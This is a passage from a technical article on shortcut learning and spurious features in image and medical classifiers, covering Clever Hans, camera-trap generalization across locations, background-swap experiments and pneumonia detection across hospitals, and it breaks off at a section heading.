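# Spurious features and shortcut learning in supervised models, from Beery, Zech, Sagawa and Geirhos to pretrained models

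## Spurious features and what was known before 2018

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but does not predict it reliably where people will use the model. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will get most of those photographs right but fail on a cow on a beach. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature. It does well on data like the training data but fails when the feature no longer predicts the answer.

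Shortcuts are a problem of supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples that already carry the right answer. Each example pairs an input *x*, such as a photograph, with a label *y*, such as "cow". The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters *θ*, and a loss function *ℓ* measures how far the model's output for *x* lies from *y*. Standard training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss over the *n* training examples:

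$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average covers only the available examples, not every example that could occur. Nothing in the formula favours horns over grass. If relying on grass lowers the average loss more than relying on horns, a model that relies on grass is the better solution.

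A model could also reach a low training loss by memorizing its examples, so practitioners shuffle the collection, train on one part and measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on the other. This is called an in-distribution test because the test examples are new to the model but drawn in the same way as the training data. It catches memorization well but cannot expose a rule based on grass. If 95% of the cow photographs in the collection show grass, about 95% will show it in each part after shuffling, and the rule will work equally well on both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues later built a taxonomy of decision rules around this point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They concluded that in-distribution data alone cannot separate a shortcut from the rule that people had in mind. Doing so requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically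 from the training data, such as photographs from a new place.

The opposite of a spurious feature is a core feature, which belongs to the thing the label names, such as the cow's body rather than the field under it. Spurious features can still reflect real relationships. Cows do graze on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to natural relationships like this one. Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used. Grass would be a good clue for a model that only labels images from a camera fixed over a pasture.

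### A worked example

Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 photographs of camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" would label 190 of the 200 photographs correctly, but only 10 of 200 in a second collection with the proportions reversed.

| Group | Photos | Rule is right on | Photos, reversed | Rule is right on |
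|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Cow on sand | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Camel on grass | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 190 (95%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |

Each of the first four rows is a group, meaning all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define groups this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where waterbirds against a land background form one group. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. In this table, the average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 0%.

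Suppose a second model looks only at the animal and makes a mistake on 6% of photographs, whatever the background. It scores 94% on the first collection, on the reversed one and on its worst group. The grass rule scores one point higher on an in-distribution test, so anyone choosing between the two models by that test would choose the grass rule. ERM would also select it if the loss counts every mistake equally.

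Training accuracy is no more reliable. A large enough model can apply the grass rule and memorize the ten exceptions, reaching 100% on every training group but still labeling the next cow on sand a camel. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to record the background of every test photograph, and if a group has only five photographs, each one changes the result by twenty points.

The example also assumes a model trained from scratch. Many models are instead pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, which means their training continues on data for a particular task. Sagawa and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned standard image and text networks. A model can therefore learn a spurious association from the task's labels or from its pretraining.

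### A horse and a legend

The problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans drew crowds in Germany by tapping out answers to questions about arithmetic, the calendar and musical chords. He was usually right, even for some questioners other than his owner, Mr. von Osten. In the usual demonstration, the questioner knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes running some series in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which he did not. Hans got 90 to 100% right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when he did not. Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance.

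Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in view or out of it. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 where he certainly could not. He was responding to tiny movements that people didn't know they were making. After asking a question they leaned slightly forward, which set him tapping, and at the right number they jerked their heads up a little, which stopped him. Once Pfungst knew the signs, he could give them on purpose and get any number he wanted.

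A less careful control would have missed that Hans needed to see the questioner. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as blind tests, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

Each demonstration in which the questioner knew the answer was an in-distribution test, so repeating it would still have suggested that Hans could count. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that machine-learning researchers adopted the horse's name for models that rely on unintended cues, and it treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another term for a shortcut.

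The best-known computer version of the tale concerns tanks, and it is probably untrue. In the usual telling, the US Army trains a neural network on photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. The network correctly classifies all the photographs held back from training, then does no better than chance on a new batch. Someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions also contradict one another. In the 1992 version, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks were photographed on the sunny day, while Marvin Minsky's version attributes the difference to how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. The Dreyfuses called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he repeated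 the story in a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman found a plausible candidate for the original dataset but ruled it out because the 1992 version predates it.

The Army did sponsor work in the 1960s on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal, who took part, recalled that it went well, and a report on its preliminary studies describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, so a network could hardly have relied on the weather. The essay suggests that the legend may have grown out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference about research of this kind. The story is worthless as evidence of shortcut learning but is a rather good illustration of it, at least in the versions where the network passes the held-out test first.

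### Measured cases

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular image collections and trained a simple linear classifier to tell which collection an image came from. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. To test whether this was only because some collections hold more cities and others more countryside, they repeated the exercise with cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to have side views of cars, and ImageNet tended to have racing cars.

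Torralba and Efros also tested whether these recognizable dataset signatures mattered to a model trained to find cars. They trained car classifiers on six datasets in turn and tested each on all six. They measured average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every picture that contains a car above every picture that does not. It averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The size of the drop varied widely. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

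Spurious features may not account for the whole loss. Torralba and Efros list several likely causes: how people select images, how photographers frame them, how annotators apply a label, and what a dataset contains as examples of "not a car". Test sets also differ in difficulty. Their classifier for people, trained on PASCAL VOC, did better on other datasets (27.1%) than on its own (20.7%). The experiment showed that accuracy on a dataset's own test images can badly overstate accuracy on other datasets, but it could not identify the features responsible.

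*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a tool for examining individual predictions. LIME makes many copies of one input with some words deleted or some image patches greyed out, runs the model on all of them, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which words or patches mattered for that prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94.0% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers then tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, where it scored 57.3%, not far above chance. They also removed many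 of the suspect words by hand and trained a second version, which scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). As with the grass and animal rules, choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

The same paper contains a much more famous example, which people often misremember. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. They chose the 20 training images by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. To test whether people would trust it, they showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine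 learning, and 10 of them did. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. This is decent evidence that trained people overlook a shortcut when they see only the predictions, but the experiment doesn't measure how often models pick up such shortcuts when nobody plants them.

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a fine-tuned deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that condenses statistics about small patches from the whole image into one long list of numbers and classifies that list. The two models had similar average precision on "horse", at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model. Bach and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through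 a model and divides its output score among the pixels. For the network, the relevant pixels lay on the horse. For the Fisher vector model, nearly all the relevance in their example was in the bottom left corner, on a photographer's copyright tag that nobody had planted there. For boats, the same model relied mostly on the water.

Heatmaps only suggest what a model relies on, and editing the image gives firmer evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) cut the tag out of horse pictures, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but hardly changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer switched from "car" to "horse". Only about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, so it cannot account for the model's whole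 score. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heatmaps for all the horse pictures and found that the model also used the horse and rider, and the wooden hurdles of show jumping.

The clustering showed that the deep network had come to use the padding at the edges of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. The software added this padding because the network needed square inputs, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output. Inspecting heatmaps by eye, across all twenty classes in the dataset, had not revealed this.

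The failures measured by 2016 all involved older or simpler classifiers. Bach and colleagues had concluded that the deep network ignored context, in part because it was more accurate and didn't need it. This suggested that shortcuts were a weakness of mediocre models and would disappear as accuracy improved. Few people could have known otherwise, because Torralba and Efros had complained that almost nobody published tests across datasets, and Ribeiro and colleagues described the usual evaluation as still using a held-out part of the same data. That practice rested on the belief that high accuracy on held-out examples shows that a model has learned the task, which the studies of 2018 tested with deep networks.

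## Animals at new camera locations: Beery et al., 2018

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one spot in the wild to take pictures automatically when heat or movement triggers it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used camera-trap pictures to test whether a deep network that identifies animals well in some places can also do so in places not included in its training data.

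Camera traps suit this question because little besides the place changes from one camera to another. When Torralba and Efros moved a classifier between datasets, the photographers, framing and labelling habits changed along with the scenery. With a camera trap, nobody chooses the shot, and the background stays nearly the same across one camera's pictures but changes completely at the next camera. Beery and colleagues also kept to one region, the American Southwest, so that the same kinds of animals live around all the cameras, although the lighting and the mix of animals differ from place to place.

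### The dataset and the split

The researchers picked 20 locations at random, which supplied 57,868 images. Experts had labeled the images either as empty or with one of 15 animal classes, some single species, such as the coyote, and others broader groups, such as birds. Some images are empty because wind and warm air also trigger the cameras. Nobody removed the hard images, so the set includes animals that are blurry, distant, half-hidden or barely lit. Each trigger produces a sequence of one to five frames, about a second apart.

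Ten of the locations supplied the training images. Beery and colleagues call these cis-locations, and call locations with no training images trans-locations. At the cis-locations, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, which gave 13,553 training images and 15,827 test images. Nine other cameras supplied 23,275 trans test images. They used the twentieth camera for validation, to decide when to stop training.

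They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have mixed in seasonal changes in vegetation and animal populations. The cis test is therefore about as close to an in-distribution test as a fixed camera allows. They also saved two versions of each network, one that did best on validation images from familiar cameras and one that did best at the twentieth camera. The second version gives a fairly generous estimate of performance at new locations, because someone installing a new camera may have no labelled pictures from unfamiliar places to use in choosing a version.

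### Classification and detection results

Beery and colleagues used Inception-v3, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it on the camera-trap pictures, once on full images and once on crops around the animals, which crowd workers had marked with rectangles. The table excludes empty frames and gives top-1 error, the share of cases in which the network's top-ranked label is wrong.

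| Input | Scoring | Error, cis | Error, trans | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | Each frame | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 | 115% |
| Full image | Most confident frame | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.83 | 95% |
| Full image | Oracle | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.77 | 92% |
| Cropped animal | Each frame | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 | 140% |
| Cropped animal | Most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.71 | 123% |
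| Cropped animal | Oracle | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.54 | 118% |

The "most confident" rows score a whole sequence by the frame on which the network is surest. The "oracle" rows count a sequence as correct if the network gets any frame right, which is too lenient for practical use but gives a best case. Even then, the error on cropped animals more than doubles at new locations. (The paper's running text gives the increase in this best case as 92%, but that figure belongs to full images. Its table has 118% for the crops.)

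Training on more images from the same cameras improved accuracy at new locations only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped images per location to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected that far more than ten would narrow the gap between familiar and new locations. They estimated that the network needs 10,000 examples of a class to get the same error at new locations as it gets with 500 at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because the lines it is based on fit the scattered results for individual classes poorly (average *r*² of 0.261).

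The ability to find animals carried over to new locations much better than the ability to identify their species. The researchers trained two versions of Faster R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around objects, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. On single frames, the detectors' mean average precision was about 77% at familiar locations and 70 to 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident frame of each sequence, the scores were 84.8% and 86.2% at familiar locations and 84.1% and 85.4% at new ones, a gap of less than one percentage point for each detector.

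Under oracle scoring, the detectors reached about 95% at familiar locations and 92 to 93% at new ones. This drop of two or three points is a relative increase in error of 56% for one detector and 39% for the other. Relative increases can look alarming when the starting error is small, which also matters for reading the classification results.

### What causes the gap

The most obvious possible explanation is the background. If one camera photographs mostly opossums, the log and bushes in front of it help a model identify opossums during training but not at other locations. Later work often treats this as the experiment's finding. For example, in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) summarizes the paper as saying that accuracy at familiar cameras is misleading largely because models learn to exploit the repeated background.

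The results on cropped images make that hard to accept as the full explanation. Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the error at new locations from 41% to under 20%. But it cut the error at familiar locations by a slightly larger proportion, so the relative gap grew from 115% to 140%. If the network had done well at familiar locations because of the background, removing the background should have increased the error there. A likely reason for the improvement at both is that the network receives images of a fixed size, so a small animal occupies many more pixels after cropping.

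The gap in percentage points did halve, from about 22 to 11, so the crop results don't rule out background as a cause either. Percentage-point gaps and ratios can give different results when the starting errors differ this much, and I know of no good reason to prefer one measure. By both measures, a large gap remains after cropping removes most of the scenery. Some of it could still come from background, because a rectangle around an animal also contains the ground under it.

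Images from different cameras also differ in ways that cropping does not remove. Some cameras use infrared light at night and others a white flash, so the same bobcat can look quite different at two sites. The angle and distance vary too. In one failure that Beery and colleagues show, the network classifies a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

Beery and colleagues found similar overall proportions of each class in the two test sets and concluded that a shift in proportions probably did not cause the drop in performance. But each location has its own mix of animals, and similar totals can hide large differences between cameras. A network could learn misleading class frequencies even if it ignored the background completely. The experiment therefore shows a large drop in performance at new locations, but not how much of it comes from a background shortcut.

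Many readers remember the paper for a cow on a beach, which was not part of the experiment. The opening figure shows three photographs of cows with the top five tags from ClarifAI.com, a commercial tagging service. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach picture it returned only tags such as "water" and "seashore", and for another the tags included "mammal" but not "cow". These tags describe the scenes reasonably well, and "cow" may have ranked sixth. The figure illustrates a spurious background well, but it is very weak evidence that the service relied on one, because it shows only three photographs and nobody outside could inspect the service's training data.

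### The iWildCam competitions

The camera-trap data soon became the basis of public competitions. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, in which models only had to detect whether a picture contained an animal. It used 292,732 images from 143 locations, with 70 locations for training and 68 others for testing. A fine-tuned Inception-v3 scored 74.1%, while the winning entry, by Stefan Schneider, scored 93.4%. Up to 5% of the labels may be wrong, so the winning score is close to the best possible. This result fits the earlier finding that animal detection generalizes fairly well to new locations.

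Schneider combined five networks he had trained from scratch on very small images. He also tried a method for removing information about location from a network's features, but it did not improve his results. Beery and colleagues had tried a similar method in the original study without success. The location information may not have been the main problem, or the methods may not have removed it.

The 2019 competition moved the test to Idaho. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) reports that a baseline network classified only 27.6% of the pictures there correctly. Idaho has moose, wolves and other animals that the cameras in the Southwest had not recorded. The baseline's training pictures of these animals all came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife pictures. The low score therefore reflects new species and a new style of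 photograph as well as new scenery, so it is weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

### Swapping the background: Xiao et al., 2020

To isolate the effect of the background, researchers have to change it while keeping the object the same. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ordinary ImageNet photographs in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet's fine-grained classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle, to create ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They then cut objects out of the photographs with a segmentation algorithm and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

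Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which can confuse a network whatever the new background shows. Xiao and colleagues therefore made two edited versions of the test set. In Mixed-Same, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. Both versions have the same editing flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the BG-gap, measures the effect of a background that no longer matches the label.

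The table shows the results for two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. One was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other only on the ImageNet pictures that belong to the nine broad classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| BG-gap, in points | 6.0 | 14.3 |
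| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two copies are almost equally accurate on the original pictures, but mismatched backgrounds lower one copy's accuracy by more than twice as much as the other's. The copy trained on all of ImageNet lost about 20 points between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand, but it had already lost 14 of those points on Mixed-Same, the control. Without that control, the researchers would have blamed mismatched backgrounds for a loss that came mostly from other effects of the editing.

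Xiao and colleagues found a BG-gap of 6 to 14 points in networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points in networks trained on the nine classes. They could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

They also trained networks on pictures with the object removed. These networks reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so ImageNet backgrounds carry a lot of information about the label.

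For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case because they searched for such backgrounds deliberately, and the drop on Mixed-Rand better shows the effect of an arbitrary swap. They also report that networks "require" the background for about 35% of images, meaning those that a network got right in their original form but wrong in Mixed-Rand. This figure is probably too high because the comparison does not subtract the effect of rough edges.

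Training on Mixed-Rand pictures largely fixed the problem. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the originals, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the test sets that contained the right object. But it did worse on the original pictures, the same trade-off as in the cow and camel example.

Bach and colleagues suggested in 2015 that more accurate networks need context less. The results of Xiao and colleagues partly support this. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, so they had learned more from the scenery, but mismatched backgrounds misled them less.

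### Swapped backgrounds in 2026

Networks still lose accuracy when the background does not fit the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds ranging from closely related to the object's class to unrelated. They tested 35 models, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. Six representative models also predicted the missing object's class in 13.3% of pictures that showed only the background, far above chance for a thousand classes.

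These figures do not show whether models have improved since 2020, because choosing among a thousand classes is much harder than choosing among nine. The steady decline also depends on how one measures relatedness. Bersch and colleagues measured it using the final layers of ten image classifiers, so two classes count as close if the classifiers represent them similarly. When they used distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, the curve had a different shape. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes with a human setting, accuracy rose as the object became less related.

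Training on swapped backgrounds still works, and it now takes less manual work. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used a few hundred hand-marked pictures to train a small network to separate objects from scenery. A second network filled the holes the objects left, and the researchers then pasted objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. They tested this on synthetic pictures of four kinds of vehicle, each shown only in certain settings during training and in different ones at test time. Their method raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% with standard training to 87.2%.

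The gain was smaller on the hardest version of Spawrious, a benchmark of computer-generated dog pictures, where worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%. The method also did well on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land and water. All these tests are artificial, and their designers put the spurious feature in the background. Roder and Schweighofer built the vehicle test themselves. At a real camera trap, differences in pose and in the light on the animal would remain after the swap.

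### New camera sites in 2026

Cropping has become normal practice for camera traps. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found that running a detector first and classifying only the cropped animals improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large dataset. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Each score combines the share of a species' pictures that the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species. Accuracy still falls in ecosystems that were not in the training data.

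The clearest recent comparison of familiar and new cameras uses WILDS-iWildCam, a benchmark in which no test location appears in training (*Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, 2025). *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model after ordinary fine-tuning had a macro F1 of 47.2 on the in-distribution test and 35.6 at new locations. The method that did best at new locations scored 49.6 and 38.1, which only reduced the gap from 11.6 points to 11.5. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 8.7 and 11.0, so the pictures from new locations do not seem to be harder in themselves, although scores that low are weak evidence.

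Accuracy at new sites can nonetheless be high. Fergus's model for British wildlife, fine-tuned from a recent open model, correctly identified 90.6% of volunteers' camera-trap pictures. In a 2020 study he cites, by Schneider and colleagues, the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its training locations to 68.7% at new ones. The two studies used different animals and cameras, so Fergus's higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has shrunk. He also had to remove some test pictures first, because 4.8% of the candidates were in the training archive. On a stricter set of 1,850 pictures, from contributors whose images did not overlap with the archive, his models and the one they built on scored about 90% with somewhat coarser labels.

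Performance drops much more when the continent changes. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report that a CLIP model with an added trainable layer, trained on African data, scored 84.77% on African pictures but 16.17% on the American pictures from Beery and colleagues. As in the Idaho competition, the animals change along with the scenery, so this is harder than moving a camera within one region.

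Even at a camera the model already knows, the images change over time. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. They gave BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on a wide range of species, a list of the animals to expect at each site. Without further training, it exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but reached only 50 to 80% at another 162.

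To adapt a model to a particular camera, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned it on all the pictures that camera had collected up to a given date, then tested it on the next period. In a detailed comparison of 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to changes in scenery and animals over time, and to the scarcity of pictures of some species. Updating fewer of the model's parameters and correcting for the imbalance between species raised the average to 82.2%. Beery and colleagues kept changes over time out of their cis test by alternating days, so their error rates for familiar cameras are probably lower than a biologist would see at the same cameras a season later.

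## Pneumonia detection across hospitals: Zech et al., 2018

Hospitals differ in some of the same ways as camera-trap locations. Each has its own machines, procedures and mix of patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital also works on X-rays from another. They then varied how strongly the hospital an X-ray came from predicted its label, which Beery and colleagues had not done.

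### The data and the network

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

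Zech and colleagues give two reasons for the very high rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, because the software that assigned them from radiologists' written reports counted an X-ray as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The researchers started with a DenseNet-121, a standard image network with about seven million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, training one version on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai data by patient, so no patient's X-rays appeared in both the training and test sets. They kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing.

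### Internal and external results

Zech et al. report results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be nearly useless here, because a model that never predicted pneumonia would be right on 98.8% of the NIH X-rays.

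| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared models' scores on new X-rays from their training hospitals with their scores at other hospitals. Three of the five comparisons showed a statistically significant drop: the NIH model at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model at NIH, and the jointly trained model at Indiana. The two single-hospital models showed no significant drop at Indiana, but this is weak evidence that they transferred well, because Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays and the NIH model's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

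The jointly trained model had the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815. But 0.815 was still the highest score of the three models at Indiana, though the confidence intervals overlap. Pooling the data did not obviously make the model worse at a new hospital, but the score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well it would do there.

### Why knowing the hospital is nearly enough

Consider a predictor that ignores the image and answers "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai X-ray and "no pneumonia" for every NIH one. Let *t* be its true positive rate, the share of pneumonia X-rays to which it answers "pneumonia", and *f* its false positive rate, the share of the other X-rays to which it gives the same answer. In a random pair of one positive and one negative X-ray, it ranks the positive one higher with probability *t*(1 − *f*). It ties if it gives both the same answer. Counting ties as half gives:

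$$\text{AUC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - f)$$

The two hospitals together have 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, of which 14,515 are from Mount Sinai, so *t* is 0.915. They have 138,648 X-rays without pneumonia, of which 27,881 are from Mount Sinai, so *f* is 0.201. The AUC is therefore about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a predictor of this kind on their test data, where the proportions differ slightly.

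The same counts go a long way towards explaining the 0.931. They divide all the possible pairs into four kinds:

| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

Suppose a model rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, and matches the jointly trained model's AUC within each hospital (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH). Its pooled AUC would be 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or about 0.929, almost exactly the same as the jointly trained model's.

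This match doesn't prove that the model recognized the hospital. Very sick patients at Mount Sinai may look different from fairly healthy ones at NIH, and the model trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the pooled test even though it couldn't have learned how the two hospitals differ. But adding the NIH training data raised that score to 0.931 while barely improving the ranking within either hospital, so almost all of the gain came from pairs of patients from different hospitals.

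The inflated score would matter in practice. Zech and colleagues set each model's threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. On the pooled test, the jointly trained model correctly cleared 70.6% of the X-rays without pneumonia. It cleared only 23.0% at Indiana and 23.4% at NIH when tested on each hospital alone, even though its training data included NIH X-rays.

### The engineered-prevalence experiment

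To test whether a difference in pneumonia rates causes this inflation, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospitals. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays.

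The fourth column below applies the formula above to each cohort, to show what a predictor that knew only the hospital would score.

| Cohort | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH Mild | 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
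| Mount Sinai Mild | 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai Severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

In the balanced cohort, the hospital does not predict pneumonia, and the internal and external scores are nearly equal. As the hospital becomes more predictive in either direction, the internal score rises but the Indiana score does not. All four unbalanced models did significantly worse at Indiana than on their internal tests.

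This is the strongest causal evidence in the study because the researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves. Each hospital's scanners, at Mount Sinai and at NIH, stayed the same across all five cohorts, so equipment differences alone cannot explain why the internal score changed. The score rose because the hospital had become a better predictor of the label and the networks used it.

The evidence that this harmed performance at Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced models scored lower there than the balanced one, which is consistent with harm. But with 39 cases, the intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for Mount Sinai Severe and 0.645 to 0.819 for Balanced). The significance tests compared each model's internal score with its own external score, not the models with one another. Moving the cases also changed the kind of pneumonia the network learned from. In Mount Sinai Severe, 99% of the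 positive examples came from the hospital with the sicker patients and looser labels, which could lower the score at Indiana without any shortcut.

### How the network could recognize a hospital

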